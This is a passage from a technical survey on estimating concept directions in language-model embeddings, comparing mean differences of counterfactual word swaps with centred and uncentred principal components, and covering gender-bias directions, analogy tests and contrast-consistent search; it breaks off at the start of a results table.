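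*One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) proposes another check: splitting the pairs at random into two halves and comparing their mean differences. With the numbers above and 500 pairs in each half, the two means should have a cosine of about 0.95. This check detects chance error but not a confound like nursing in unmatched data, since both halves would contain it.

### Which inputs to average over

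The mean difference depends on D as much as on the model. *Do vision models know that three is three?* estimated directions for changes such as "clean to dirty" or "2 to 3" within one type of image, such as handwritten digits, and tested each direction on that type and on others, such as photographs of fingers. Across 46 models, the directions did better than chance in 99.1 percent of tests within a type but only 52.2 percent of tests across types. We could compute an average over digits and fingers together for any of these models, including those in which the two have unrelated directions.

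For text, researchers choose mainly between templates and natural sentences. Templates such as "The ___ addressed the crowd" are easy to keep grammatical, but they cover a narrow range of contexts. *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (2020) instead took sentences from large and varied bodies of text and swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she". Removing the gender component estimated from these sentences reduced bias more than removing one estimated from simple templates. This favours natural text for reducing bias, but it isn't direct proof that natural text gives a more accurate direction.

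A mean over natural text gives frequent words most of the weight, so it is largely a pronoun difference, because pronouns are far more common than words for monarchs. In the earlier table, man to woman had an average difference of (5, 3) and king to queen (3, 5). Weighting the two pairs equally gives (4, 4), while giving man to woman 90 percent of the weight gives (4.8, 3.2), which is 11 degrees away. Equal weights suit a question about gendered words in general, and natural weights suit one about the text that a model usually processes.

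Sood's method assumes that incidental changes average out over many pairs, but changes that most pairs share don't average out. For example, female pronouns are rarer than male ones. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) addresses this by choosing 50 pairs for each of 23 concepts, with word frequency and grammatical form held constant. This is harder for gender, because a few pronouns make up so much of the data. Sood suggests measuring the side effects instead, by checking whether the differences along the concept direction correlate with changes in the text's length, sentiment or predictability.

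If a researcher swaps in both directions without adjusting the signs, the male-to-female and female-to-male differences cancel in the average. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which swaps the gender, role or education of simulated survey respondents, reverses signs where necessary so that a positive change always means a move in the same direction, such as towards "woman".

Once the signs are aligned, swapping in both directions can cancel side effects of the editing itself. Suppose that every edit adds a trace o to the embedding because edited sentences sound slightly less natural than originals. Turning a male sentence female then changes the embedding by g + o, where g is the effect of the gender change. Turning a female sentence male changes it by −g + o, which becomes g − o once the sign is reversed. The mean is g if the two groups are equal in size, g + 0.6o if 80 percent of the originals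 are male, and g + o if all of them are. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* reports that over 80 percent of the people referred to with gendered pronouns in OntoNotes are male, so swapping every sentence in such a collection leaves much of the trace in the mean unless the researcher reweights the two groups.

Some swapped sentences are worse than slightly unnatural, as when "she gave birth" becomes "he gave birth", an example from *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019). A few such errors have a limited effect on a mean. If 4.4 percent of swaps are faulty, the rate found in an earlier check of 500 sentences, any effect the errors share appears in the mean at no more than 4.4 percent of its size. Errors concentrated in one topic are a bigger problem, so researchers often drop that topic. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models prioritize emergency patients,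 left out 22 cases involving pregnancy or conditions such as prostate complaints and kept 9,346 that could be swapped. Dropping such cases is sensible, but the resulting average no longer covers pregnancy, where gender may matter most.

A researcher can also remove a concept instead of replacing it, for example by comparing "she" with "the patient". *Walk the Talk?* (2025) warns that a model may then infer the missing value from correlated information, such as a name. The mean difference would be too small, because the model would still represent many of the supposedly neutral patients as women. Replacing one value with another reduces this problem, since the text then states a definite value.

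### What the average hides

The mean difference has the same form as an average treatment effect, which *CausaLM* (2020) defines as the difference in mean outcomes between a treatment group and a control group. Here the swap is the treatment and the embedding is the outcome. In a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so nobody observes the effect on an individual. With a language model, researchers can embed both versions of every text, so reporting only the average discards the effect they observed on each text. *CEBaB* (2022), a dataset for testing explanations of text classifiers, defines both the effect of changing a concept in an individual text and the average effect.

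The mean difference can hide how the individual differences vary. If half the differences are (3, 4) and half are (3, −4), the mean is (3, 0), which describes neither group. If they are (0, 4) and (0, −4), the mean is zero, although every swap moves the embedding by four units. Stereotypes could cause this kind of cancellation. Changing "he" to "she" makes a sentence about a nurse more typical and one about a plumber less typical. If the model represents how typical a sentence is, these changes may largely cancel over a balanced set of occupations. The mean difference would then show little sign of the association between gender and occupation that a bias study is meant to detect.

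When Braun added mean differences to the model's internal vectors, the average effect was in the intended direction, but about a third of the test inputs showed the opposite effect.

To try to improve the average, *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) computes a mean direction for each of five pairs of instructions, finds the largest group in which every two directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7, and averages only that group. In matched comparisons, the new vector did better than the average of all five directions 67 percent of the time. But a short pilot test selected this method for only 6 of 60 combinations of model and concept. Dropping the other directions also changes D, so the new vector describes the inputs that agree and may describe the rest poorly.

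To test whether a mean describes an individual pair, the pair has to be left out of the mean. Otherwise it is partly being compared with itself. Suppose that n differences have equal lengths and are all at right angles to each other, so that they have no common direction at all. Each still has a cosine of 1/√n with their mean, which is 0.2 for 25 pairs and 0.45 for 5. *Do vision models know that three is three?* avoids this by comparing each difference d(xₖ) with the mean of the others:

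m̂₋ₖ = (1/(n − 1)) Σ d(xⱼ), summed over all j except k

In the example with unrelated directions, this gives a cosine of exactly zero.

Leaving one pair out of the mean may not be enough if other pairs nearly duplicate it. In the earlier table, the king–queen difference in the sentence about the crowd is (3, 6). Its cosine with the mean of all four differences is 0.95, and with the mean of the other three it is 0.90. One of those three is also a king–queen difference, and leaving it out too lowers the cosine to 0.84. This last figure is the relevant one for a claim about gender in general, because that mean was computed without the words being tested. For a claim about new contexts, the researcher should leave out every pair that uses the same template as the test pair.

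## The principal component of the differences

Instead of averaging the differences, a researcher can look for the direction along which they are largest. The projection of one difference onto a unit vector u is d(x) · u. It can be positive or negative, so we square it and average over all inputs. The first principal component is the u that makes this average as large as possible, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds it. Whether this direction has anything to do with the concept depends on whether the mean difference is subtracted first, a step that many descriptions of PCA treat as routine.

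### What subtracting the mean removes

The average of a squared number equals its variance plus the square of its mean. For the projections, this gives

E[(d · u)²] = variance of (d · u) + (m · u)²

where m is the mean difference. The same relation holds for all directions at once. Let S be the covariance matrix of the differences, a table with the variance of each entry and the covariance of every two entries. Let ddᵀ be the table of all products of two entries of d. Then

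E[ddᵀ] = S + mmᵀ

The left side is the uncentred second moment. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (Honeine, 2014) uses this relation to compare PCA with and without first centring the data (subtracting the mean from every point).

Ordinary PCA centres the data, which removes mmᵀ and leaves only S. This makes sense for most data, where the mean only gives the location of the cloud of points, but the mean of the differences is the part that all the swaps share, which is what the researcher wanted to find. If every swap changes the embedding by exactly the same vector, the differences have no variance and, as Im and Li point out, their first principal component is undefined, even though each difference is the vector the researcher wanted.

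Suppose the concept changes the first coordinate by 2 in every pair, while a nuisance variable, such as topic, moves the second coordinate up or down.

| Differences | Mean | First component, centred | First component, uncentred | Uncentred share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (2, −1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 4/5 = 80% |
| (2, 3) and (2, −3) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 9/13 = 69% |

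Centring turns the differences in the top row into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which leaves only the nuisance. Without centring, the average squared projection is 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, so the first component is the mean direction. In the bottom row the nuisance is larger and the averages are 4 and 9, so the first component is the nuisance direction with or without centring.

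Centred PCA can still find the concept if the swap affects some inputs much more strongly than others. For example, differences of (1, 0) and (5, 0) become (−2, 0) and (2, 0) after centring, which lie along the first coordinate. Because the method relies on this variation, a concept is hardest to detect when the swap has the same effect on every input.

### Keeping the shared direction

The simplest remedy is not to centre. Sood does not centre, although he calls his matrix a covariance. Software often centres data automatically, so it is easy to do by accident. In the programming language R, for example, the standard covariance function subtracts the mean, but users who compute PCA with the singular value decomposition, another common method, must subtract it themselves (Kim and You, 2023, *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*). Two studies that both report "PCA on the differences" may therefore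 have computed different things.

Another remedy is to subtract the midpoint of each pair from e(x) and e(x'), which leaves −d/2 and +d/2. These 2n vectors average to zero, so centring them again changes nothing. Their second moment is a quarter of that of the differences, so the components and their shares stay the same. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for changing a model's output by adding vectors to its internal states, offers both this version and PCA applied directly to the differences.

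A researcher can also flip the sign of each difference at random, as Beaglehole and colleagues do when they compute PCA directions. Flipping d to −d leaves ddᵀ unchanged but brings the mean close to zero, so centring removes only about 1/n of the total on average, where n is the number of pairs. This is unreliable with two pairs, because half the time both signs come out the same and centring removes the shared direction. With hundreds of pairs, the loss is negligible.

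None of these remedies helps with the differences (2, 3) and (2, −3), where the nuisance is simply larger than the concept. Suppose that variation along the mean direction is uncorrelated with variation at right angles to it, as in both examples. The first uncentred component is then the mean direction if

|m|² + (variance along m) > (largest variance in any direction at right angles to m)

In the examples this compares 4 with 1 and 4 with 9. If the two kinds of variation are correlated, the component tilts away from the mean. Kim and You give a bound for the general case. The cosine similarity between the first uncentred component and the mean is at least c, ignoring the sign, if

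|m|² ≥ (λ_max − λ_min) / (1 − c²)

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest variances of the differences in any direction. For a cosine of 0.9, |m|² has to be about 5.3 times the gap between them. This is sufficient but not necessary, since the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) fail the test and still give exactly the mean direction.

Kim and You add that their condition is more likely to hold as the number of data points grows. However, the quantities in their version are sums over the data that all grow at the same rate, so more data alone does not make the condition more likely to hold. For example, with a million copies of (2, 3) and (2, −3), the principal component is still the nuisance direction.

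The condition depends on the largest variance in any one direction, not on the total. Suppose |m| = 1 and the total variance is 25, roughly the ratio in Braun's data. If the variance is spread evenly over 100 dimensions, each has 0.25, and the mean direction comes first with 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. But if a single nuisance, such as the length of the text, had a variance slightly above 1.25, about 5 percent of the total, it would come first instead. The mean difference would still point in the right direction, as long as the nuisance averaged out.

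### The arbitrary sign

If u maximizes the average squared projection, so does −u, because (d · u)² and (d · (−u))² are equal. An algorithm can return either, and the sign may differ between layers or change after a software update. The mean difference doesn't have this ambiguity, since it always points from the original to the swapped version.

Researchers use labels to choose the sign of a component. *EasySteer* compares the average projection of examples with the concept to that of examples without it, and reverses the component if the first average is smaller. With paired data, this amounts to checking the sign of m · u. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a majority rule over labelled examples. The two rules can disagree, for example when three differences have projections of 1, 1 and −5, because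 the majority is positive but the average is negative.

If the vote is close, the component may not represent the concept. For (2, 3) and (2, −3), the projections onto the first component are 3 and −3, so neither rule can choose a sign. Sood's method includes a similar check, which tests whether the sign of each pair's projection matches the direction in which the concept changed. If it matches in only about half the pairs, the component probably doesn't represent the concept, however large its share.

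The algorithm also returns a component of length 1, so its length doesn't show how far a typical swap moves an embedding. A researcher who wants to add the component to a model's internal states has to choose a length separately.

### The gender direction of 2016

PCA on word differences became a standard way to study bias after *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, which applied it to static word2vec embeddings with 300 dimensions, trained on Google News. The researchers kept 26,377 common words and phrases and scaled every vector to length 1. They then chose ten pairs:

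- she–he, her–his, herself–himself
- woman–man, girl–boy, gal–guy, female–male
- daughter–son, mother–father
- Mary–John

These ten differences were not nearly parallel, and the paper gives several reasons. The pairs carry different biases, and some of the words have other meanings. For example, "man" can be an exclamation or a verb, and a law can "grandfather" an old arrangement. Chance variation in word counts also adds noise. Combining the pairs was meant to reduce the influence of any one of them.

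Before doing so, the researchers checked each pair against human judgment. Crowd workers suggested words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", or by stereotype, such as "sewing". The researchers took the 50 most frequent female and 50 most frequent male suggestions of each kind, and classified each word by which member of a pair it was closer to. She–he classified 92 percent of the definitional words and 89 percent of the stereotypical ones correctly, while Mary–John classified 75 percent and 87 percent. Names therefore matched stereotypes better than definitions, and a direction built from them would probably do the same.

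The researchers scaled the ten differences to length 1 and computed their principal components. The first explained most of the variance, far more than any other, and they took it as the gender direction, g. Their algorithm centres each pair at its midpoint, which preserves the direction the pairs share. PCA squares the differences, so without scaling, a difference twice as long as the others would count four times as much. With scaling, the first component's share of the variance is the average squared cosine between the differences and g. A share of just over half corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.71, or an angle of 45 degrees, so a component can explain most of the variance and still be far from parallel to the individual differences.

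The paper then used g to measure bias in a set N of words that should be neutral, such as occupations:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

The sum runs over the words w in N, and |N| is the number of words. The absolute value prevents "nurse" on the female side from cancelling "captain" on the male side. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 0, any word that is not exactly perpendicular to g counts as fully biased. With c = 1, each word counts in proportion to the absolute value of its cosine, so three words with cosines of 0.2, −0.1 and 0 have a score of 0.1.

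For 327 occupations and c = 1, the score was 0.08. The paper concludes that many occupation words have a substantial component along the gender direction, but 0.08 is less than twice what chance would give if embeddings were spread evenly. A random direction in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with any fixed vector. This chance level falls as the number of dimensions rises, to about 0.025 for vectors with 1,024 entries, the size of ELMo's. The score of 0.03 that Basta and colleagues found for ELMo is therefore not directly comparable with word2vec's 0.08.

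The order of the occupations is stronger evidence. The researchers projected them onto the she–he difference and asked crowd workers how stereotypical each one was. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.51. The projections also had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those from a GloVe embedding trained on web pages. An average of absolute cosines discards this information, because it would be the same if "nurse" were on the male side and "captain" on the female side.

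A projection of zero also does not mean that a word is neutral. Both "male" and "female" had positive projections onto g, which is the female side. The researchers speculate that phrases such as "male nurse" explain the positive projection of "male". The projection of "female" was still larger, so the difference within the pair had the expected sign.

### How large a share is large

With n differences, the first component's explained share is always at least 1/n. The differences span at most n dimensions, so at most n components have nonzero shares, and these add up to 100 percent. For ten pairs the minimum is 10 percent, which occurs when the differences have equal length and are all at right angles to each other, and so have nothing in common. Ordinary centring removes one dimension and raises the minimum to 1/(n − 1).

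Unrelated differences usually exceed the floor because some of them point in similar directions by chance. For ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, the first component's expected share is about 13 percent. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* computed this baseline by averaging over 1,000 draws. The random vectors' shares declined gradually from one component to the next, without the gender pairs' sharp drop after the first.

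Random vectors are a weak baseline, however, because embeddings are not spread evenly in all directions. If many words differ along one dominant direction, for example from frequent to rare, differences between arbitrary words will also have a large first component. Using pairs of random words from the same model accounts for this. Basta and colleagues used vectors of random words for their ELMo baseline. For a fair comparison, the random pairs should match the gender pairs in number, scaling and centring. Pairs such as "woman" and "girl" would be an even closer control, because they use similar words without a change of gender.

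With very few pairs, even a high share is weak evidence of a common direction. For the two gender differences from the first section, (4, 3) and (3, 4), the first uncentred component has 98 percent of the total. For the wrongly paired ones, (0, 8) and (7, −1), it has 59 percent, but the minimum for two pairs is 50 percent. This component is also 66 degrees from the one for the correct pairs.

### One difference per sentence or one per word pair

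With static embeddings, ten word pairs give ten differences, but contextual embeddings give a difference for each sentence in which a word is swapped. Basta and colleagues applied PCA to all the differences at the swapped words, one for each sentence they sampled. The alternative is to first average each word's vectors over many sentences, then apply PCA to the ten differences between the averages.

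Averaging each word pair's differences over sentences before finding the components removes most of the variation between sentences, which can make the first component look much more dominant. Suppose that each difference is the sum of a shared part, a part due to the word pair and a part due to the sentence, with squared lengths of 1, 1 and 8. Suppose also that all of these parts are at right angles, with the sentence parts spread over many directions. With ten word pairs in 100 sentences each, the first uncentred component accounts for about 11 percent of the total squared length if we use all 1,000 differences. If we average over the sentences first, the squared length of the sentence part shrinks from 8 to 0.08 and the first component's share rises to about 53 percent, even though the model is the same.

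The larger share describes typical word vectors, and the smaller one describes word vectors in a single sentence. Basta and colleagues found that the first component was less dominant in ELMo than in static embeddings, and suggested that ELMo might therefore be less biased. But variation between sentences would lower the first component's share even if the gender part of the differences had not changed.

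Pronouns also get most of the weight unless the sample is balanced, as they do in a mean over natural text. The 2016 analysis used ten pairs of static embeddings and counted each pair once.

### More than one dimension

A concept may need several directions. PCA gives a natural way to find them, because the second component is the direction with the largest average squared projection among those at right angles to the first, and so on. The projection of a vector v onto the space spanned by the first k components b₁ to bₖ is

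v_B = (v · b₁) b₁ + ... + (v · bₖ) bₖ

The 2016 algorithm already allowed any k. It also accepted sets of words as well as pairs, so that researchers could study biases about race or religion. If a set contains words for three religions, subtracting their mean leaves three vectors that add up to zero. These vectors lie in a plane, so a single direction generally can't represent all the distinctions between the religions.

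Sood suggests that k will usually be between 1 and 10. He measures both the explained share and the error from replacing a difference with its projection onto the chosen components. If we keep only the first component of (2, 3) and (2, −3), the difference (2, 3) becomes (0, 3). The missing part has length 2, which is 55 percent of the original length. His split-half check compares the spaces computed from the two halves. This makes more sense than comparing individual components, because two components with nearly equal shares can rotate into each other from one sample to the next while the plane they span barely changes. If a few components explain little, or the halves disagree, his procedure is to report that the data do not support a concept space for that model.

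*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) combines the mean difference with principal components. The method groups the embeddings with a property into K clusters, and those without it into another K, then takes the differences between the two sets of cluster centres. It keeps the average of these differences and adds the leading principal components of what remains, with weights that depend on the input. Centring the differences doesn't lose their mean, because the method stores it separately. The remainder can vary along at most 2K − 2 dimensions, or 8 for five clusters on each side, even if the embeddings have thousands.

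Extra dimensions capture more of the concept's variation between contexts but can also capture nuisances. In the example with (2, 1) and (2, −1), adding a second component raises the explained share from 80 to 100 percent, and all of the gain comes from the nuisance.

### When the shared direction is the nuisance

In some experiments, researchers should remove the mean. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues presented in 2023, is a method for finding a direction for truth in a language model without using information about which statements are true. For a film review, for example, it creates one version that ends with the label "positive" and another that ends with "negative", only one of which is correct.

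Every such pair changes the label from "negative" to "positive", so the differences share a part unrelated to truth. The part due to truth changes sign, because the positive label is true for some reviews and false for others. The differences therefore look like (2, 3) and (2, −3), where the 2 is now the nuisance and the 3 is the concept. Burns and colleagues remove the shared part by subtracting the mean of the positive versions from each positive version, and the mean of the negative versions from each negative version. They also rescale each group.

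Their method then searches for a direction along which the two versions of each review get opposite and confident scores. It reached an average accuracy of 71.2 percent. Taking the first principal component of the differences reached 69.2 percent, and a related method that looks for two clusters reached 69.8. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the first principal component achieved about nine-tenths of the search method's gain over guessing. The contrast pairs and the normalization therefore explain much of the success, and the specialized search adds little. The two-point gap is also smaller than the standard deviations of the accuracies, which were between 3 and 5 points.

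There is a mathematical reason for the similar results. Let X and Y be the scores of the two versions along some direction, each with a mean of zero. The variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The squared terms are large when the scores are far from zero, and −2E[XY] is large when the two scores have opposite signs. PCA maximizes this variance, so it favours confident and consistent scores without a separate rule for either.

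PCA is useful here because the sign of the concept is unknown for each pair, so averaging the differences would cancel the concept out. Without labels, the component's arbitrary sign is also harder to resolve. The component can sort the answers into two groups, but determining which group is true requires other information.

### Mean or principal component

When the sign of each swap is known, the mean difference does better than PCA on the differences in most recent comparisons. Using seven datasets about an AI assistant's behaviour, such as whether it refuses requests or seeks wealth, Im and Li added each kind of vector to a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and tested it on questions with two possible answers. The mean difference did better on all seven datasets, with an average accuracy of about 75 percent against 53 percent for PCA. The gap was largest on questions about self-awareness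 (80 against 32 percent) and smallest on survival instincts (64 against 58) and wealth seeking (62 against 56).

Im and Li's plots suggest why. For corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, the examples with and without the behaviour differed in a direction nearly at right angles to the principal component. Centring the data, which subtracts the mean, can produce this pattern, and Im and Li describe PCA with centring. Their results are therefore good evidence against centred PCA, but weaker evidence against PCA that keeps the mean.

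Ribeiro and colleagues compared the mean difference with the principal component on computer code, using pairs of correct and incorrect programs and four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used the direction from each method to pick the correct program out of four candidates. In one setting on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks that use external libraries, the mean difference picked correctly in 69 to 72 percent of tasks, depending on the model, and the principal component in 61 to 66 percent. The mean difference was also better overall on HumanEval, a set of simpler tasks, but by less. The choice of method accounted for 14 percent of the variation in accuracy on BigCodeBench and 3 percent on HumanEval.

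Ribeiro and colleagues explain the choice between PCA and the mean as a trade-off. PCA misses correctness if something else, such as formatting, varies more, while the mean mixes correctness with everything else that differs systematically between the two groups. This explanation is correct but incomplete. They too describe centring the differences first, and centred PCA can miss a constant effect of correctness even when no other effect is larger.

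Centring can't explain every failure of PCA. Beaglehole and colleagues tried to make two models translate Python programs into JavaScript by adding a vector. They used random sign flips, which prevent centring from removing the mean difference, but their PCA vectors still produced no valid translation. For translation between human languages, PCA, the mean difference and several regression methods all worked about equally well. PCA may have failed on the programs because they differed more in some other respect than in their language, as in the example with (2, 3) and (2, −3), but the experiment didn't test this.

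Two directions can also differ and still have similar effects. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared mean differences with first principal components of the embeddings. For sentiment in a Llama model, the cosine between the two vectors was −0.54, but their effects on the output differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The difference in effects was below 0.27 standard deviations in every condition. A cosine of −0.54 is an angle of 123 degrees, so the paper overstates the contrast when it describes the two sentiment vectors as pointing in nearly opposite directions. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. Similar effects are only informative if both vectors change the output noticeably, since two vectors that did nothing would also have similar effects.

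*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) examined the overlap more directly by removing the principal component of one set of differences from mean vectors computed at other token positions. For mean vectors based on both the prompt and the answer, this lowered the success rate by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. So part of these vectors' effectiveness came from their component along that direction.

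For labelled swaps, the mean is the better default. The first uncentred component is a useful check on it and takes almost no extra computation, since both come from the same differences. If the two vectors nearly align, the shared change is also the largest one. If the angle between them is large, something other than the shared change dominates the differences, and the researcher should identify it before naming either vector after the concept.

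## Whether the differences share one direction

A set of embedding differences can have a mean or principal component even if the differences share no direction. Treating either one as the direction of a concept therefore requires evidence that the differences point the same way, and that they do so because of the concept. Researchers first looked for this evidence in analogy tests.

### What analogy tests measure

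An analogy test applies the king–queen arithmetic to many questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" An answer counts as correct if the right word's embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the result. Lee and colleagues cite an accuracy of 75 percent for GloVe on tests of this form, but less than 30 percent on a larger one, the Bigger Analogy Test Set. So the famous examples are a poor guide to word relations in general.

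Even a correct answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search usually excludes the words in the question. Suppose "king" is at (10, 0) and "queen" at (10, 2), with all other words much farther away. The difference from king to queen is then (0, 2). Here are two possible differences between "man" and "woman":

| Woman minus man | Cosine with queen minus king | Nearest word | Nearest word, excluding "king" |
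|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | 1 | king | queen |
| (0.5, −0.5) | −0.71 | king | queen |

With (0, 0.5), the two gender differences are exactly parallel, but the model fails the test unless the search excludes "king", because the step from "man" to "woman" is too short. With (0.5, −0.5), the differences point in largely opposite directions, but the model still passes if the search excludes "king", because "queen" is the closest word to "king". That closeness doesn't depend on "man" and "woman".

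In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested a language model on analogies and kept the words in the question among the possible answers. In some tasks, such as turning "code" into "coding", wrong answers were often words from the question. They also point out that no model can pass this test on opposites. If a constant vector v led from "possible" to "impossible", it would have to lead from "impossible" back to "possible" too. Adding v twice would then return to the starting point, so 2v = 0 and v would be zero.

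### Measuring agreement directly

Analogy scores depend on the directions of the differences, their lengths, and which other words are nearby. Directional agreement depends only on the directions. Braun measures it by the cosine similarity between each pair of differences and between each difference and the mean of all the differences.

The two measures give very different numbers for the same data. Scale n differences to length 1, and let c be the average cosine between two of them. Their average cosine with their own mean is then

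√(c + (1 − c)/n)

For 250 differences, an average cosine of 0.25 between pairs gives an average cosine of 0.50 with the mean, and 0.04 between pairs gives 0.21. Even when the average cosine with the mean is 0.50, two typical differences are about 76 degrees apart. Studies that report cosines with the mean will therefore seem to find more agreement than studies that compare the differences with each other.

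Braun also divides the average length of the differences by the length of their mean. This ratio is 1 if all the differences point the same way and grows as they cancel each other out. For the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4), it is 5/3.

### Agreement between output words

Park and colleagues tested whether differences between unembedding vectors, which a model uses to score possible next words, point in a similar direction. For each of 27 concepts, they took the difference for one word pair, such as queen minus king, and projected it onto the mean difference of the other pairs. They used a special inner product, which affects angles and is discussed in the next section. As a baseline, they projected the differences for 100,000 random word pairs onto the same direction.

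In 26 of the 27 concepts, the pairs' differences lay much further along the direction than the random differences did. The 26 included gender, plurals, capital cities, translations between languages, and rarer synonyms, such as "terrible" for "bad". The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts, such as "bus" and "seats". Some directions come from very few word pairs. Plurals had 63 pairs, but possessive pronouns had only 4, so each test of possessive pronouns used a direction estimated from three pairs.

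Leaving out the tested pair avoids circularity, but the test is still more lenient than an analogy test. Matching every country with the wrong capital would barely change the average projection, because neither it nor the mean difference depends on which word is paired with which. The result shows that capitals differ from countries in a consistent direction, but not that adding the vector to Austria gives a point closer to Vienna than to Paris. Differences between mismatched pairs would be a stricter baseline than differences between random words.

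This matters less for gender, because a gender direction only has to separate female words from male ones. It may also explain the one failure. A part such as a seat is also a thing, so the words for things and the words for parts may not differ much as groups. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The larger limitation is that these are output-word vectors, which don't change from sentence to sentence. Such changes could make the differences agree less, so the results are only indirect evidence about how Llama 2 represents a king in text it has read.

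Jiang and colleagues offer a reason why differences between output word vectors, such as queen minus king and woman minus man, should align. Training pushes each difference towards a vector that separates the same two contexts, one that calls for a male word and one that calls for a female word. They prove that, in a simplified version of this problem with fixed context embeddings, gradient descent (the standard training method) makes all such differences point the same way in the limit.

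In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the differences between contexts aligned less reliably than those between output words. When small models learned from every combination of the concepts, the average cosine between differences was at least 0.97 for both. Real language lacks many combinations, so they also trained models with some missing. With 10 concepts, the average cosine was 0.95 for output words and 0.78 for contexts. With 12, it was 0.90 and 0.55. They note that insufficient training may explain part of the drop, but aligned differences between output words don't guarantee aligned differences between contexts.

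### Pairs of contexts

Jiang and colleagues also tested real contexts in Llama 2, namely the translated passages and Winograd sentences described earlier. For each pair of languages, they averaged the differences between the embeddings of a passage and its translation, then computed the cosine of this average with the average output-word difference for each of Park and colleagues' 27 concepts. The direction from French to Spanish passages aligned better with the matching output-word direction than with unrelated ones, such as plurals. Differences between the Winograd contexts also aligned better with the matching output-word differences than with others. The cosines were lower than in the simulations, and Jiang and colleagues describe the alignment as partial.

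The match between the two directions is unlikely to be an artefact of the passages, since the other direction came from a list of single words. This makes it more convincing than agreement within one dataset. However, the translation test compares two averages, so it doesn't show whether the differences for individual passages agree. The test also used absolute cosines, so a vector pointing from Spanish to French would have scored the same as one pointing from French to Spanish.

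### Agreement inside the model

Between the input and the final layer, an embedding contains much besides the concept under study, including the word's spelling, its grammatical form and information used to predict the next word. Feucht and colleagues tested whether this other information hides the agreement between the differences. They put each word after a fixed phrase, as in "She travelled to Athens", ran Llama 2 on the text and took the embedding at the last token. They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, counting one as correct if the expected word's embedding was closer to the result than that of any other word in the task.

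With the raw embeddings, the accuracy was 47 percent. Feucht and colleagues then transformed the embeddings using attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head has a fixed matrix that determines what it passes on from a token, and earlier work had identified some heads that copy a word's meaning and others that copy its exact tokens. Adding up the matrices of the 80 strongest meaning-copying heads and multiplying each embedding by the result raised the accuracy to 80 percent. Adding up the matrices of all the heads did worse on tasks such as capitals and family words, so the improvement depended on choosing the right heads. The token-copying heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding".

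They reduced the transformation from 4,096 dimensions to 256 without losing accuracy. Differences can therefore point in the same direction within a small subspace but in different directions in the full space. For example, (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but they are identical if we ignore the second coordinate.

This also calls for caution, because a researcher can produce agreement by discarding enough dimensions. In one dimension, any two differences have a cosine of 1 or −1. The result is credible because the heads came from a study of copying, not from a search for dimensions in which the analogies work.

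In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) kept the word fixed and changed its context, which is the reverse of a concept swap. They placed each of about 1,000 words w in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: w.", and in five others, such as "Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by w." They subtracted the word's embedding in the neutral sentence from its embedding in each of the others. In 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the first principal component explained only 7 to 15 percent of the variance in these differences. They conclude that context moves each word in its own direction and that no single vector captures the variation.

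However, another of their figures suggests that the differences point in fairly similar directions. The mean squared angle between the differences and their average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, or a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees. Unrelated vectors in so many dimensions would be about 90 degrees from any fixed direction. If the differences have equal lengths, a typical angle of 50 degrees implies that the first uncentred component accounts for at least 40 percent of their total squared length. The 7 to 15 percent must therefore come from PCA with centring, which leaves out the shared direction.

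Context moved the words in a largely common direction, with substantial but systematic variation around it. Concrete words tended to be closer to the average direction than abstract ones, with rank correlations between −0.21 and −0.41 in the four models for which Hu and colleagues report them. The pattern of differences in one model also predicted the differences for new words in other models better than chance. But every word went through the same change of template, so the common direction may reflect the wording of the two sentences more than anything about emotion or perception.

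### Rotations instead of constant shifts

A change can be regular without adding the same vector each time. Lee and colleagues cite studies that found that some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. If each day has a fixed vector, the seven differences from one day to the next, starting and ending at Monday, add up to zero, so their mean is also zero. But if the days are evenly spaced on a circle, the same rotation of about 51 degrees takes every day to the next.

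The same operation can change two vectors in different directions, so comparing the differences by cosine can fail to detect it. For example, a quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The differences are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are at right angles and so have a cosine of zero.

Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, propose that a change such as negation can move embeddings in a different direction for each sentence. They studied models that give each sentence one embedding and scale it to length 1, so all the embeddings lie on a sphere. Their method rotates each original sentence's embedding to a common reference point, applies the same rotation to the step towards the altered version, and averages the rotated steps. To predict the altered version of a new sentence, it rotates the average step back to that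 sentence's position.

They compared this with the mean difference, in a version that also keeps its predictions on the sphere, and with one fixed rotation for all sentences. The scores are cosines between the predicted and actual embeddings of the altered sentences:

| Method | English grammar (BLiMP) | English meaning (SICK) | Across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
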